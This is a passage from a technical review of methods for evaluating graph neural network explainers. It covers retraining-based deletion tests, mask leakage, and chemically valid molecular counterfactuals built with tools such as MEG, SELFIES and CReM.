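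Amara and colleagues attribute these results to unfamiliar graphs, but the size of the explanations probably contributed. They cut the explainers' output to ten edges but scored the three artificial rankings at full size. Random gives nearly every edge some weight, and Inverse covers about 76% of the edges on MNISTbin, where the correct explanation covers 24%. Both therefore had the usual advantage of larger explanations.

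Their control experiment is more convincing. They built a dataset called BA-HouseGrid, in which each graph is an 80-node random graph with two to five houses or two to five grids attached, and the attached shape determines the label. Neither shape contains the other, unlike the house and the ring in BA-2Motifs. The GIN classified every test graph correctly. The shapes account for only 6.5% of the edges, so removing other edges first should not reduce accuracy until most edges are gone.

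Without fine-tuning, accuracy fell under all three rankings, including Inverse. With fine-tuning, Inverse caused no loss, Random started to lower accuracy after 20% of the edges were removed, and Truth caused a sharp drop after 10%. On MUTAG, removing the uninformative edges first also lowered the original model's accuracy, but not the fine-tuned model's. The original model's losses under Inverse therefore did not come from missing information about the label.

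### Explainers that do no better than random

Amara and colleagues then applied GInX-Eval to 12 explainers on six datasets. Removing random edges lowered the retrained model's accuracy more than removing the edges chosen by Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients, Occlusion, RCExplainer or PGExplainer. Removing the edges chosen by GNNExplainer and three other explainers lowered it about as much as removing random edges. This contradicts the ordinary scores, which ranked Occlusion and the gradient-based methods above GNNExplainer.

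But Random also did about as well as Truth on every dataset except Benzene, so a tie with Random is little evidence about an explainer's quality. Amara and colleagues point out that a random selection includes some of the correct edges, and removing a few of these can be enough to match Truth. On BA-2Motifs, where they compare methods with 30% of the edges removed, a random selection removes at least one edge of a six-edge house 1 − 0.7<sup>6</sup> = 88% of the time.

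On MUTAG, the comparison has a different weakness. The correct explanation covers 3.9% of the edges, but Amara and colleagues compare methods at 10%, so about 60% of the edges that Truth removes are arbitrary. Also, with a random half of the bonds removed, the fine-tuned model was still right 85% of the time, compared with 91% on intact molecules, and Amara and colleagues conclude that many edges are redundant. The remaining atoms probably also help the model stay accurate, since their features identify the elements and the label depends partly on groups such as NO<sub>2</sub>.

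*On Discrepancies between Perturbation Evaluations of Graph Neural Network Attributions*, by Rezaei, Dizaji and colleagues, reached a different ranking. It retrains a GNN from scratch on only the edges an explainer rates most important and, separately, on only those it rates least important. A good explainer should give high accuracy in the first case and low accuracy in the second. GNNExplainer did about as well as random selection, which fits the GInX-Eval results. Grad-CAM, which GInX-Eval places below random, was relatively stable across datasets and networks.

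PGExplainer's results varied most. On BA-2Motifs, it found both the ring and the house when it explained a GCN, but missed one of them when it explained a GIN. When Rezaei and colleagues added a third class of graphs with triangles, PGExplainer did no better than random. They conclude that retraining can't serve as a general benchmark, and recommend retraining only for comparing explainers on a particular network, dataset and explanation size.

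### The retrained model is a different model

Retraining tests a different model from the one the explainer describes. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that a drop in accuracy is still good evidence that something the original model used is gone. If everything it used were still in the data, the new model could learn the same rule and do equally well. Rezaei and colleagues are more cautious, because training can also fail for other reasons, such as poor optimization. They draw firm conclusions only when the new model does well, since the remaining edges must then have been predictive.

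The argument is weaker when accuracy does not drop. Suppose most mutagenic molecules in a dataset contain both an NO<sub>2</sub> group and a certain ring, and the model uses only the NO<sub>2</sub> group. An explainer correctly selects that group. After its removal, the fine-tuned model learns to use the ring and stays accurate, so the correct explanation gets a poor score. Hooker and colleagues suggest removing features at many levels, since accuracy should fall once all the evidence is gone. This can reveal that some of the evidence was redundant, but not which evidence the original model used.

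Their own test on artificial data shows how far the two models can differ. Each example has 16 features,

$$\mathbf{x}=\frac{\mathbf{a}z}{10}+\mathbf{d}\,\eta+\frac{\boldsymbol\epsilon}{10}$$

and the label is whether the hidden number z is positive. The vector **a** is zero except in four places, so only four features contain z. All 16 contain the same noise η, in different amounts, plus a little noise **ε** of their own. When Hooker and colleagues removed the 12 features without z first, the original linear model quickly lost accuracy, while retrained models lost none until all 12 were gone. They present this as a failure of testing without retraining.

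However, a linear model fitted to these data does use the 12 features, to estimate η and subtract it from the other four. The early loss of accuracy is therefore a correct sign that Hooker and colleagues' original model depends on the 12 features. Retraining hides this dependence because a new model can cancel the noise using only the four remaining features, so it doesn't need the other 12 to predict the label.

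*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) proves that a ROAR score can improve even when an explanation loses all its information about the model. In its example, an input has two random bits and the label equals the first. The model is equally likely to rely on either bit, and the explanation names the one it relies on. Replacing every explanation with "the first bit" removes all information about the model, but the ROAR score improves because a retrained model can only guess the label without that bit.

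They found a similar effect on real images. Blurring the importance scores can't add information about the model, yet it improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons. ROAR favours explanations that highlight solid patches. On a dataset of bird photographs, retrained accuracy was 71% with a random half of the pixels removed and 28% with a random rectangle of the same area removed. On graphs, a similar bias might favour explainers that return one connected piece over those that return scattered edges, but the study covers only images.

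Rezaei and colleagues saw the mismatch on graphs when they trained a GIN and a GCN on the edges that Grad-CAM had selected to explain a GIN. With 30% of the edges kept, the GCN learned to classify BA-2Motifs much better than the GIN did.

Retraining is better suited to finding what in the data predicts the label. For this purpose, *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) trains new GNNs that must rely on the explanations, then tests them on data that differ from the training data. If an explanation captures a real cause of the label, the new GNN should handle the change better than an ordinary one. A good result is evidence that the explanation captures such a cause, but the original model may still have used something else.

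### When the pattern of removal gives away the label

Retraining also lets a model learn from the position of what was removed. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, describe a task in which a network must decide whether an object is on the left or right of an image. A good explanation method selects the object, so the test blanks out the left side in one class and the right side in the other. A retrained network can tell the classes apart by the position of the blank area, so its accuracy stays high and the good explanation gets a bad score.

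They express the problem with mutual information. With C for the class, M for the mask that records which pixels are missing, and x′ for the altered image,

$$I(x';C)=I(C;x'\mid M)+I(C;M)-I(C;M\mid x')$$

The left side limits how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which the test is supposed to measure. The second is the information in the mask, and the third subtracts the part of that information that the altered image does not reveal. If every missing pixel has the same fill colour, the altered image reveals the whole mask, so the third term is zero and the mask's information counts in full.

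This leak can be large. On the image dataset CIFAR-10, Rong and colleagues trained a network on the masks alone, with no pixel values, and it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network given the full images.

Hard removal on a graph leaves no fill colour, but the pattern of removed edges can still be visible. Suppose a perfect explainer ranks the motif edges first in BA-2Motifs and the test removes five edges per graph. The ring disappears because it has five edges, while the house has six and keeps one. A fine-tuned GNN could learn that a leftover edge means "house" and classify every graph correctly, which would make the perfect explanation look uninformative. Soft removal makes the pattern easier to detect, because the zero weights mark the removed edges.

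Rong and colleagues respond by making the mask hard to detect. They replace each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. Retraining then made little difference to the ranking of explanation methods. The rankings with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84 when the most important pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the least important were removed first, compared with 0.15 and 0.09 with a fixed fill colour. They therefore drop the retraining, which cuts computing time by about 99% and lets them test the original model. A missing edge has no neighbouring values to average, so a graph version would need another source of plausible replacements.

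Rezaei and colleagues noticed that removing edges from test graphs could leave shapes that reveal the class, so they tested on intact graphs instead. This means the model trains on fragments but must classify whole graphs. On the 188 molecules of MUTAG, training on only a few edges per molecule gave an accuracy of 65%, which fell to 17% when they also removed the isolated atoms. With two classes, 17% is worse than guessing, so missing information can't be the only cause of the low accuracy.

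### Fine-tuning once on random deletions

Another way to stop the leak is to train on deletions that don't depend on the explanation. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) studied explainers in which one model selects features and another predicts from the selection. When the two are trained together, the selection can encode the answer. Their test, EVAL-X, uses a separate predictor trained to predict from any subset of the input.

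F-Fidelity, by Zheng and colleagues, applies this idea to the deletion test. They make a copy of the model and fine-tune it on inputs with a random share missing, up to a limit β, which they set to 10%. They then delete random parts of the explanation, as in robust fidelity, but never more than 10% of the whole input. With s for the size of the explanation and n for the size of the input, the share of the explanation to delete is

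$$\alpha^{+}=\min\Big(\alpha^{+}_{\text{orig}},\ \frac{\beta n}{s}\Big)$$

They set α<sup>+</sup><sub>orig</sub> to 0.5, which deletes half of an explanation unless that exceeds the limit on deletions. For an input of 1,000 elements, the limit is 100. An explanation of 60 elements therefore loses 30, while one of 400 loses 100, a quarter of its elements, instead of 200. The sufficiency score has the same limit on deletions outside the explanation. The copy has therefore trained on inputs with about as much missing as those in the test.

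Although F-Fidelity takes its scores from graph research, Zheng and colleagues tested it only on images, time series and text. They added increasing amounts of noise to an explanation, so that the correct ranking was known, and checked whether each test recovered it. For Grad-CAM explanations of a ResNet on the image dataset CIFAR-100, the ideal correlation for the necessity score is −1. The correlation was −0.60 for F-Fidelity, 0.20 for robust fidelity, 0.81 for the ordinary score and 0.99 for ROAR, which almost perfectly reversed the ranking. On text, all the tests they compared recovered the ranking almost perfectly.

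The reason for the difference is probably how well each model copes with missing input. Zheng and colleagues measured accuracy, in percent, before and after masking a random 10%:

| Model and data | Original, intact | Original, masked | Fine-tuned, intact | Fine-tuned, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, images (CIFAR-100) | 73.2 | 41.8 | 73.1 | 73.0 |
| LSTM, boiler sensor readings | 80.1 | 61.5 | 77.2 | 73.2 |
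| LSTM, sentences (SST2) | 82.5 | 79.8 | 82.7 | 79.2 |

They recommend running this check first and fine-tuning only if the original model loses a lot of accuracy. The check would be just as easy to run on a GNN.

F-Fidelity is also faster than ROAR, because it uses the same fine-tuned copy of the model for every explainer. Testing two explainers took 4,026 seconds, compared with 7,378 for ROAR, and each further explainer adds about 550 seconds instead of roughly 3,700.

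The copy is still a different model from the original. Zheng and colleagues found that a higher β made the copy more robust but lowered its agreement with the original's predictions, and they regard a β of 10% as a reasonable compromise. Even when the two models make the same predictions, they may use different evidence. In the images the paper shows, Grad-CAM highlighted similar regions for both models, which mildly supports the view that they use the same evidence.

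Randomly deleting edges during training would get the model used to disconnected graphs, which solves one problem with datasets such as BA-2Motifs, but it could also teach the model wrong labels. Fine-tuning keeps the original labels even when a deletion turns a house into a ring. If each edge has a 10% chance of removal, about 6% of the houses (0.1 × 0.9<sup>5</sup>) lose only the edge between the square and the roof, and the model is trained to classify the resulting rings as houses.

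### A separate evaluator for knowledge graphs

Uniform random deletion works poorly for knowledge graphs, which store facts as edges between entities, such as a person and a birthplace. A GNN can fill gaps in a knowledge graph by predicting the missing entity from a given entity and relation. *RAW-Explainer* (Kubo, Lamichhane and Difallah, 2025) explains such predictions with as few as 25 edges, from graphs with 87,000 to 1.1 million training edges. An explanation is therefore far smaller than any graph the model was trained on.

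RAW-Explainer learns which edges to keep by checking whether a GNN can still predict the right answer from the weighted graph. This GNN is a separate evaluator trained on graphs with edges missing, not the original model. Kubo and colleagues keep the evaluator fixed while the explainer learns, because otherwise it could adapt to the explainer and start using edges that the explainer had marked as unimportant.

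The useful edges usually lie close to the entity in the query, but uniform deletion removes nearby and distant edges at the same rate. At a deletion rate of 90%, a path of three edges survives only one time in a thousand, while thousands of irrelevant edges remain elsewhere. An explanation, by contrast, contains only a few connected edges near the query. Kubo and colleagues therefore make deletion more likely the farther an edge is from the query entity, up to a maximum.

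They tested the evaluators on four knowledge graphs, scoring each by how high it ranked the correct answer. An evaluator trained with uniform deletion did better than the original GNN at every level of random edge deletion. They then gave the evaluators only the part of the graph within a certain number of steps of the query entity. On WN18RR, a graph of relations between words, the uniform version got worse as the radius grew from three to five steps, even though it had more edges. The distance-based version improved steadily and generally did better on all four graphs.

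These experiments show that the evaluator answers queries well from partial graphs, but they don't show that it uses the same evidence as the original GNN. This matters less for Kubo and colleagues, who want explanations that preserve the true answer instead of the model's prediction. To compare the explainers, they return to the original GNN and give it only the selected edges. They accept that such small graphs differ from those it was trained on, but argue that the comparison is fair because every explainer is tested under the same conditions. The difference may still affect some explainers more than others, since some return one connected piece and others return many fragments.

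## Altering molecules by the rules of chemistry

A retrained model handles damaged graphs better, but it is a different model from the one the explainer described. With molecules, researchers can instead keep the original model and restrict the edits so that every altered graph is still a molecule. Chemists know much about which structures can exist, and a program can apply some of that knowledge automatically.

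### Four demands on an altered molecule

"Is itself a molecule" can mean several things, and an edit that meets one demand may fail the next.

| Demand | A structure that fails it | How researchers check it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct valence | A carbon atom with six bonds | A fixed rule for each element |
| Chemical stability | A triple bond in a six-atom ring | Lists of unstable groups, calculation or experiment |
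| Ease of synthesis | A complex ring with one atom swapped at a hard-to-reach site | A score based largely on how common the molecule's parts are |
| Likeness to the training data | Methane, for a model trained on drugs | Distance from the training molecules |

Valence is the easiest chemical rule to check automatically. RDKit, a free chemistry toolkit, checks it in a routine called sanitization. Passing shows little more than that the structure is formally consistent. Sarvmaili (2026) notes in *MPGE* that passing does not show that anyone could make the molecule, that the molecule is likely to occur, or that its real properties have changed.

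Passing a valence check also does not show that a molecule is stable. In a six-atom ring with a triple bond, every atom can have the right number of bonds, but bending the normally straight triple bond into the ring strains the molecule so much that it reacts almost at once. In *Explaining Graph Neural Networks with Large Language Models*, He, Zheng and colleagues (2024) describe structures that pass RDKit's check as "chemically stable", but they checked only valence.

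Requiring that the altered molecule be easy to synthesize is even stricter. A program can often swap nitrogen for carbon at many positions without breaking valence rules, but *Enabling Synthetically Feasible Molecular Editing in Drug Discovery* notes that making such a change at one chosen site in a long chain or ring can require sophisticated catalysts.

Only the last requirement directly concerns whether a model's output is reliable. The other three matter because chemists made and measured most of the molecules in the usual training sets, so a structure that fails one of them is probably unlike the molecules the model was trained on. A molecule can meet all three and still be unlike the training data. Methane, for example, is stable and easy to obtain, but a model trained on drugs has never processed anything that small.

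### Side groups, ring atoms and hydrogens

Toluene is a benzene ring that carries a methyl group, CH<sub>3</sub>. Deleting this side group leaves benzene, a common molecule. Deleting a carbon from a benzene ring breaks the ring open, and the result depends on how the program stores the bonds. RDKit can store the ring's bonds as "aromatic", a type that is valid only inside a ring. The five leftover carbons then fail sanitization. If the program first rewrites the ring with alternating single and double bonds, the leftover carbons pass sanitization and form penta-1,3-diene, an open chain.

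Even deleting the methyl group leaves benzene only if the program fills in the missing hydrogen. If the graph lists every hydrogen, the ring is left one hydrogen short, because a deletion test never adds atoms. If the explainer selected only the methyl carbon, its three hydrogens also remain as disconnected nodes. MUTAG's graphs omit hydrogen and Mutagenicity's include it, so the same deletion can leave a valid molecule in MUTAG but not in Mutagenicity.

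Deleting atoms can also leave the remaining atoms with outdated features. *Enhancing Chemical Explainability Through Counterfactual Masking* (Janisiów, Kochańczyk and colleagues, 2025) uses models whose atom features include the number of attached hydrogens and the number of neighbours. In such a model, the ring carbon bonded to toluene's methyl group has three neighbours and no hydrogen. If a test deletes the methyl group without updating the features, the carbon keeps those values. The remaining structure is benzene, where that carbon should have two neighbours and one hydrogen, so the model's input matches no molecule. Rebuilding the molecule and recomputing its features avoids this.

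Sarvmaili's fragment search cuts a single bond outside any ring, keeps one of the two pieces, restores the missing hydrogens and runs the RDKit check. This leaves rings intact, but the search cannot remove a piece from the middle of a molecule and keep both ends.

### Explainers that ignore the rules

He and colleagues measured how much a valence check matters for counterfactuals, graphs close to the original that the model classifies differently. They ran five methods, some adapted for this task, and counted how often each changed the prediction, then counted only the results that passed the check.

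| Method | AIDS | Mutagenicity | BBBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 100% → 0.25% | 66% → 0% | 23% → 0.7% |
| CF-GNNExplainer | 100% → 0.25% | 50% → 0% | 34% → 0% |
| RegExplainer | 100% → 0.25% | 100% → 0% | 100% → 0.7% |
| CLEAR | 100% → 2.6% | 100% → 4.9% | 100% → 9.6% |
| LLM-GCE | 100% → 0.25% | 100% → 13.5% | 100% → 38.3% |

The AIDS dataset labels molecules by activity against HIV, and BBBP labels them by whether they cross from the blood into the brain. On AIDS, every method changed the prediction every time, but almost none of the resulting graphs obeyed valence. LLM-GCE, He and colleagues' own method, uses a language model to choose which chemical groups to swap and then a neural network to build the graph. The language model's knowledge of chemistry seems to help on BBBP, but most of the results there still violate valence.

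The few successes of CLEAR, which generates whole graphs with a neural network, are also misleading. Most of its passing results were disconnected carbon atoms, according to He and colleagues. A program that fills in hydrogens treats each lone carbon as methane, so a graph made of such atoms has no valence errors.

More recently, Hu and Liu (2026) reported the same faults in *GCFX*, their paper on a new generator. GCFExplainer, which searches by random edits, produced a "hexavalent" carbon and a "tetravalent" fluorine, although fluorine normally forms one bond. CLEAR again tended to produce meaningless fragments. Hu and Liu's own generator learns from real molecules and gives legitimate structures in the examples they show. However, their scores measure changed predictions, coverage and the size of the edits, not the share of results that could exist.

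Following the rules makes predictions harder to change. On BBBP, Sarvmaili's plain edge deletion changed the prediction in 54.6% of attempts, while the fragment search changed it in 27.4%. This is consistent with the suspicion that many predictions change because the graph is broken, but it doesn't prove it, because the two searches explore different edits. Plain deletion could remove up to eight bonds of any kind and kept every atom. The fragment search made at most three cuts, could not cut rings, and discarded atoms along with the bonds.

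Sarvmaili also removed every bond from a sample of graphs, leaving only loose atoms. Depending on the dataset, the model kept its predicted class and at least 80% of its confidence in 49% to 92% of cases. For these models, a stable prediction after heavy deletion is weak evidence about whether the deleted bonds mattered.

### Rules inside the search

The simplest way to apply the rules is to generate edits freely and discard the invalid ones, but the table above shows how little may survive. Numeroso and Bacciu (2020), in *Explaining Deep Graph Networks with Molecular Counterfactuals*, restrict the edits themselves. Their method, MEG, uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a high numerical reward. At each step it changes atoms or bonds, and it can choose only changes that keep the molecule chemically valid. For a classifier, the reward for turning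 molecule G into G′ is

$$R=-\alpha\,f(G')_y+(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{sim}(G,G')$$

where y is the class that the model originally predicted and α sets the balance between changing the prediction and staying close to G. One option for the similarity, sim, is Tanimoto similarity. It lists the small substructures in each molecule and divides the number they share by the number that occur in either.

When the model predicts a quantity instead of a class, the first term becomes the size of the change in the prediction. This term is negative if the new prediction is closer to the original molecule's true value, so MEG gets no reward for correcting the model's error.

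Pentachlorophenol, for example, is a pesticide that barely dissolves in water. Its molecule is a benzene ring with five chlorine atoms and one OH group. The model predicts a solubility of −4.01 on a base-10 logarithmic scale. One of MEG's edits removes the oxygen and adds a hydrogen to the ring carbon, which would otherwise be one bond short. The prediction falls to −5.93, which means the solubility is about 83 times lower. The edited molecule's similarity to the original is only 0.31, probably because most of the substructures in such a small molecule include the changed site or border on it. Weighting the 1.92 change in the prediction and the similarity equally gives a reward of (1.92 + 0.31)/2, or about 1.1.

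Like a deletion test, this edit checks whether the model relies on the oxygen, but it uses a complete molecule. The result also makes chemical sense, since OH groups attract water.

Other edits are harder to interpret. In one case, adding a single carbon atom changed the prediction from toxic (probability 0.78) to non-toxic (0.94). Numeroso and Bacciu call this potentially dangerous because it suggests that what the model has learned about toxicity is fragile. They also criticize GNNExplainer in cases where MEG changed the prediction by editing atoms that GNNExplainer had not selected. That criticism is weaker when the edit adds an atom, because the atom is new evidence and its effect doesn't show that the model had relied on the atoms around it. The paper reports only individual molecules, so it doesn't show how often either problem occurs.

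### Rules inside the notation

Chemists often write molecules as text. In SMILES, the older notation, changing a character at random can easily produce a string that does not describe a valid molecule. *Self-Referencing Embedded Strings (SELFIES)* (2019) introduced a notation in which every string decodes to a valid molecule. The decoder tracks how many more bonds each atom can form and ignores whatever does not fit.

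SELFIES guarantees valid valences, but changing one symbol can change much of the molecule. The SELFIES string for diethyl ether has five symbols, C, C, O, C and C, with the hydrogens left out. Replacing O with F attaches a fluorine to the second carbon. Fluorine forms only one bond, so the decoder drops the last two carbons and returns fluoroethane. *De Novo Generation of Hit-like Molecules from Gene Expression Profiles* (2024) gives this sensitivity as one reason for choosing SMILES over SELFIES.

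MMACE, a method by Wellawatte, Seshadri and White, finds counterfactuals by editing SELFIES strings. Janisiów and colleagues describe it as inserting, deleting or replacing parts of the string, and in their experiments it made up to two such changes per molecule. It needs only the model's outputs, so it works with any model.

The notation does not guarantee that edits to the molecule are small, so a separate check has to measure similarity. *Beyond generative models* describes a procedure that writes one molecule in 50,000 different orders, converts each version to SELFIES and makes between one and five random changes, for a total of 250,000 strings. It then decodes the strings and measures how similar each resulting molecule is to the original.

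### Fragments already seen in the same place

*CReM* (Polishchuk, 2020) takes the rules from known molecules. The program cuts each known molecule at up to four single bonds outside its rings and stores every fragment in a database, together with a description of the atoms around the cuts. To edit a new molecule, it cuts out a part and inserts another fragment that has the same surroundings in a known molecule. For example, if the database contains both a methyl group and a chlorine attached to the same kind of ring, CReM can replace one with the other. It can also replace a piece in the middle of a molecule, which Sarvmaili's search cannot do.

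The radius setting determines how many bonds away from the cut the surroundings must match. At radius 3, CReM can distinguish a nitrogen in an amide (next to a C=O group) from one in an ordinary amine, but at smaller radii it cannot always do so. A larger radius makes the edits more conservative. At radius 3, about 1.56 million molecules from ChEMBL, a public database of drug-like compounds, gave 51.7 million combinations of fragment and surroundings.

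CReM guarantees correct valence, but the user can control ease of synthesis only indirectly, by favouring common fragments, choosing a larger radius, or building the database from simple molecules. When Polishchuk kept only molecules with a complexity score of at most 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 5, the database shrank to 4.1 million combinations. *Expanding accessible chemical space for fragment-based enumeration by orders of magnitude*, which extends the method, also treats the radius as the way to tune ease of synthesis.

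How closely the altered molecules resemble the training data depends on how similar the compounds that supply the fragments are to those in the training data. Fragments from drug-like compounds suit a model trained on drugs, but they could produce unfamiliar molecules for a model trained on, say, the 188 nitroaromatic compounds in MUTAG.

### Filling the gap many times

A single replacement may have an effect of its own. If a researcher swaps a methyl group for chlorine and the prediction changes, either the loss of the methyl group or the arrival of the chlorine could be responsible. Counterfactual masking, the method of Janisiów and colleagues, addresses this by trying many replacements. An explainer marks the important atoms, the researcher removes them, and a generator fills the gap again and again. The original prediction is then compared with the average prediction for the filled molecules:

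$$\Delta=f(G)-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}f(G_m)$$

Here G<sub>m</sub> is the molecule with the m-th replacement. Suppose the model predicts a solubility of −2.0 for the original molecule and −3.0, −3.5, −2.5 and −3.0 for four versions with the marked fragment replaced. Those four average −3.0, so the marked fragment raises the predicted solubility by 1.0 relative to these replacements.

This score compares the fragment with the generator's replacements, whereas a deletion test compares it with its absence. If an OH group makes a molecule soluble and most of the replacements also attract water, the score will be small even though the model relies on the OH group. The score therefore depends on the choice of generator, and a learned generator can add its own biases.

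Janisiów and colleagues tried two generators. CReM works with whole rings, so it replaces an entire ring even if the explainer marks only one of its atoms. DiffLinker, a neural network by Igashov and colleagues, builds a connecting piece atom by atom in three-dimensional space. It can complete a partly removed ring, but it sometimes produces molecules that nobody could make or that break the rules of valence.

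The filled molecules can also serve as counterfactuals when the prediction changes. Janisiów and colleagues marked the top 20% of atoms with Grad-CAM, which scores atoms using their states inside the network and the gradient of the prediction. They compared the results with MMACE's on three drug-safety datasets. The last column is a standard score of how hard a molecule is to make, from 1 (easy) to 10 (hard).

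| Source of the counterfactual | Candidates that changed the prediction | Similarity to the original | Difficulty of synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMACE | 18–39% | 0.52–0.65 | 3.3–3.7 |
| CReM | 8–30% | 0.44–0.52 | 2.7–3.1 |
| DiffLinker | 15–61% | 0.41–0.46 | 3.6–3.9 |
| Most similar training molecule from the other class | 100% | 0.30–0.37 | 2.5–3.1 |

MMACE's molecules stay closest to the original, while CReM's are about as easy to make as real ones. In one example, the model predicted that a molecule would block hERG, a channel in heart cells. Grad-CAM marked a positively charged amine, a common feature of such blockers. CReM replaced the amine with neutral groups, which a chemist would expect to weaken the blocking. MMACE also changed other parts of the molecule, and one of its results had a triple bond in a ring. GNNExplainer gave no usable counterfactual because deleting the atoms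 it selected broke the molecule into pieces.

### Does masking hide the fragment?

Feature zeroing keeps the masked atoms and their bonds in the graph, so the model can still detect the fragment's size and shape. Suppose a model averages the final states of all atoms, and two molecules share a 10-atom core but have masked fragments of 2 and 12 atoms. Even if every masked atom ended with a state of zero, the model would divide the core's total by 12 in one molecule and by 22 in the other.

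Janisiów and colleagues measured this leak with pairs of molecules that share a common part. If masking hides everything else, the model should make the same prediction for both. They split molecules from a solubility dataset into fragments and searched PubChem, a public database, for larger molecules that contain each fragment. For each fragment, they chose the pair with the largest difference in predicted solubility and masked the parts that the two molecules do not share. The model was a GIN that averages its atom states. The table gives the average gap between the two predictions after masking.

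| Attachment points of the masked part | No masking | Features set to zero | CReM | Pairs that CReM could handle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2.81 | 2.08 | 1.68 | 454 of 517 (88%) |
| Several | 2.52 | 1.60 | 1.32 | 341 of 638 (53%) |
| One or several | 2.91 | 1.80 | 1.72 | 510 of 783 (65%) |

CReM has the smaller gap in every row, but the two methods cover different pairs. Zeroing works on any molecule, while CReM works poorly with more than two attachment points. CReM's average leaves out the pairs it could not fill. If those were the hardest pairs, CReM would look better than it is.

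Based on the published numbers, selection alone could explain CReM's lead with one attachment point only if zeroing had an average gap of about 5.0 on the 63 pairs CReM left out. That seems unlikely, since zeroing's overall average is 2.08. With several attachment points, zeroing would need an average of 1.9 on the missing pairs, compared with 1.60 overall, which is quite possible. So only the result for one attachment point is good evidence that CReM hides more than zeroing does. Computing zeroing's average gap on just the pairs CReM included would show whether selection explains the lead.

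With one attachment point, 74% of the original gap remains on average after zeroing, and 60% remains with CReM. CReM brought the gap almost to zero in more pairs than the other methods did, while zeroing widened the gap in some pairs.

CReM's remaining gap is surprising, because in the one-attachment case both molecules lose a part from the same place. If the generator drew from the same fragments both times, the two averages should converge as the number of samples grows. Perhaps there were too few samples, or the replacements depended on the size of the removed part. CReM has a setting for replacement size, and DiffLinker's replacements fill about the same space as the removed part. Either could preserve some information about that part.

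### A lower score for the explainers

Janisiów and colleagues then used masking to test explainers. For each molecule, an explainer picked the 10% of atoms that most raised the prediction and, separately, the 10% that most lowered it. Masking the first group should lower the prediction, and masking the second should raise it. The score is the share of cases in which the prediction moved as expected, and guessing gives 50%. The experiment used 300 molecules from each of five datasets and 18 trained networks per dataset. The table shows the range of average scores across the datasets.

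| Explainer | Features set to zero | CReM | DiffLinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 76–84% | 63–76% | 54–59% |
| Integrated Gradients | 70–84% | 52–68% | 53–54% |
| GNNExplainer | 55–62% | 52–60% | 51–52% |
| Saliency (plain gradients) | 52–63% | 49–53% | 49–52% |
| Random | 50% | 49–50% | 50% |

Janisiów and colleagues suggest that leaked structure may inflate the scores obtained by zeroing. The results for Integrated Gradients offer some support, as its score fell from 76% to 52% on one dataset when CReM replaced zeroing. Integrated Gradients usually compares the input with one whose features are all zero, so a test that zeroes features uses the explainer's own reference point. Di Mauro and colleagues found a similar advantage when the test removed edges the same way the explainer did.

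A lower score isn't necessarily more accurate. DiffLinker's scores are the lowest of all, most likely because its replacements are poor. CReM can also underrate a correct explanation. If the model relies on an amine and CReM replaces it with another amine, the prediction may barely change, or may change in the wrong direction. Because CReM replaces whole rings, it often changes atoms that the explainer never marked.

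No one knows the correct explanations for these datasets, so the experiment cannot show which score is closer to the truth. The CReM score is more relevant to a chemist, who wants to know what happens when a realistic alternative replaces a fragment. Grad-CAM's scores of 63% to 76% show that its marks often predict the direction of the resulting change. Scores varied widely between networks, with standard deviations of 10 to 21 points for Grad-CAM with CReM, so small differences between explainers mean little.

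The test is also somewhat circular, because the explainer helps choose the replacements on which it is judged. Janisiów and colleagues ran the explainer on each altered molecule and discarded those in which the new atoms pushed the prediction in the same direction as the old ones, but more strongly. They reasoned, sensibly, that a replacement that strengthens the effect has not masked it.

For some explainers, however, this filter comes close to keeping only the replacements that give the expected result. In a simple network that averages its atom states and applies one linear layer, Grad-CAM's atom scores add up to the prediction, apart from constants. Suppose the marked fragment contributes 0.6 and the rest of the molecule 0.3. The filter discards any replacement that contributes more than 0.6, so nearly every remaining replacement lowers the total, unless the edit also changes the contribution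 of the rest.

Random scores stay at 50% after the same filter, so filtering alone does not produce a high score. Explainers have an advantage if their scores track the model's output on the altered molecules. That is a merit, but it doesn't show that they found the right atoms in the original molecules. The filter also selects a different set of molecules for each explainer. Reporting the results without the filter, or using one explainer-independent filter for all, would make the comparison fairer.

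### Whether the real property changes too

A valid molecule can still receive a wrong prediction. The carbon atom that MEG added changed the model's prediction from "toxic" to "non-toxic", but the new molecule may be just as toxic as the original. Teufel, Leinweber and Friederich (2025), in *Improving Counterfactual Truthfulness for Molecular Property Prediction through Uncertainty Quantification*, call a counterfactual truthful if the real property changes along with the prediction.

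They define this for properties that are numbers. With y for the true value and ŷ for the prediction, the error is ε = |y − ŷ|. The counterfactual has its own true value y′ and error ε′, and it is truthful if

$$[\,y'-\varepsilon',\;y'+\varepsilon'\,]\cap[\,y-\varepsilon,\;y+\varepsilon\,]=\emptyset$$

which means that the two error ranges do not overlap. Suppose the original has a true value of 1.0 and a prediction of 1.1, so its range is 0.9 to 1.1. A counterfactual with a true value of 1.8 and a prediction of 2.0 has a range of 1.6 to 2.0 and is truthful. If the model had predicted 3.0 instead, the range would be 0.6 to 3.0 and the counterfactual would fail, even though the real value did rise. Each range contains both the true value and the prediction, so in a truthful counterfactual the two always move in the same direction.

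Teufel and colleagues found counterfactuals without reinforcement learning, by listing every molecule that adding, deleting or substituting one atom or bond could produce. This was feasible because molecules are small and valence rules out many edits. They kept the ten molecules with the largest change in prediction.

Checking whether a counterfactual is truthful requires the true property value of a molecule that may never have existed. The evaluation therefore used a version of logP, a measure of how a substance divides between oil and water, that RDKit computes by formula for any molecule. Up to 95% of the counterfactuals were truthful.

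That figure is probably close to the best case, because the formula is so regular that the models predicted it almost perfectly on the test molecules. For one variant that predicted slightly less well, only 77% of the counterfactuals were truthful. Measured properties are noisier, and near an activity cliff the real value can jump while the prediction barely changes.

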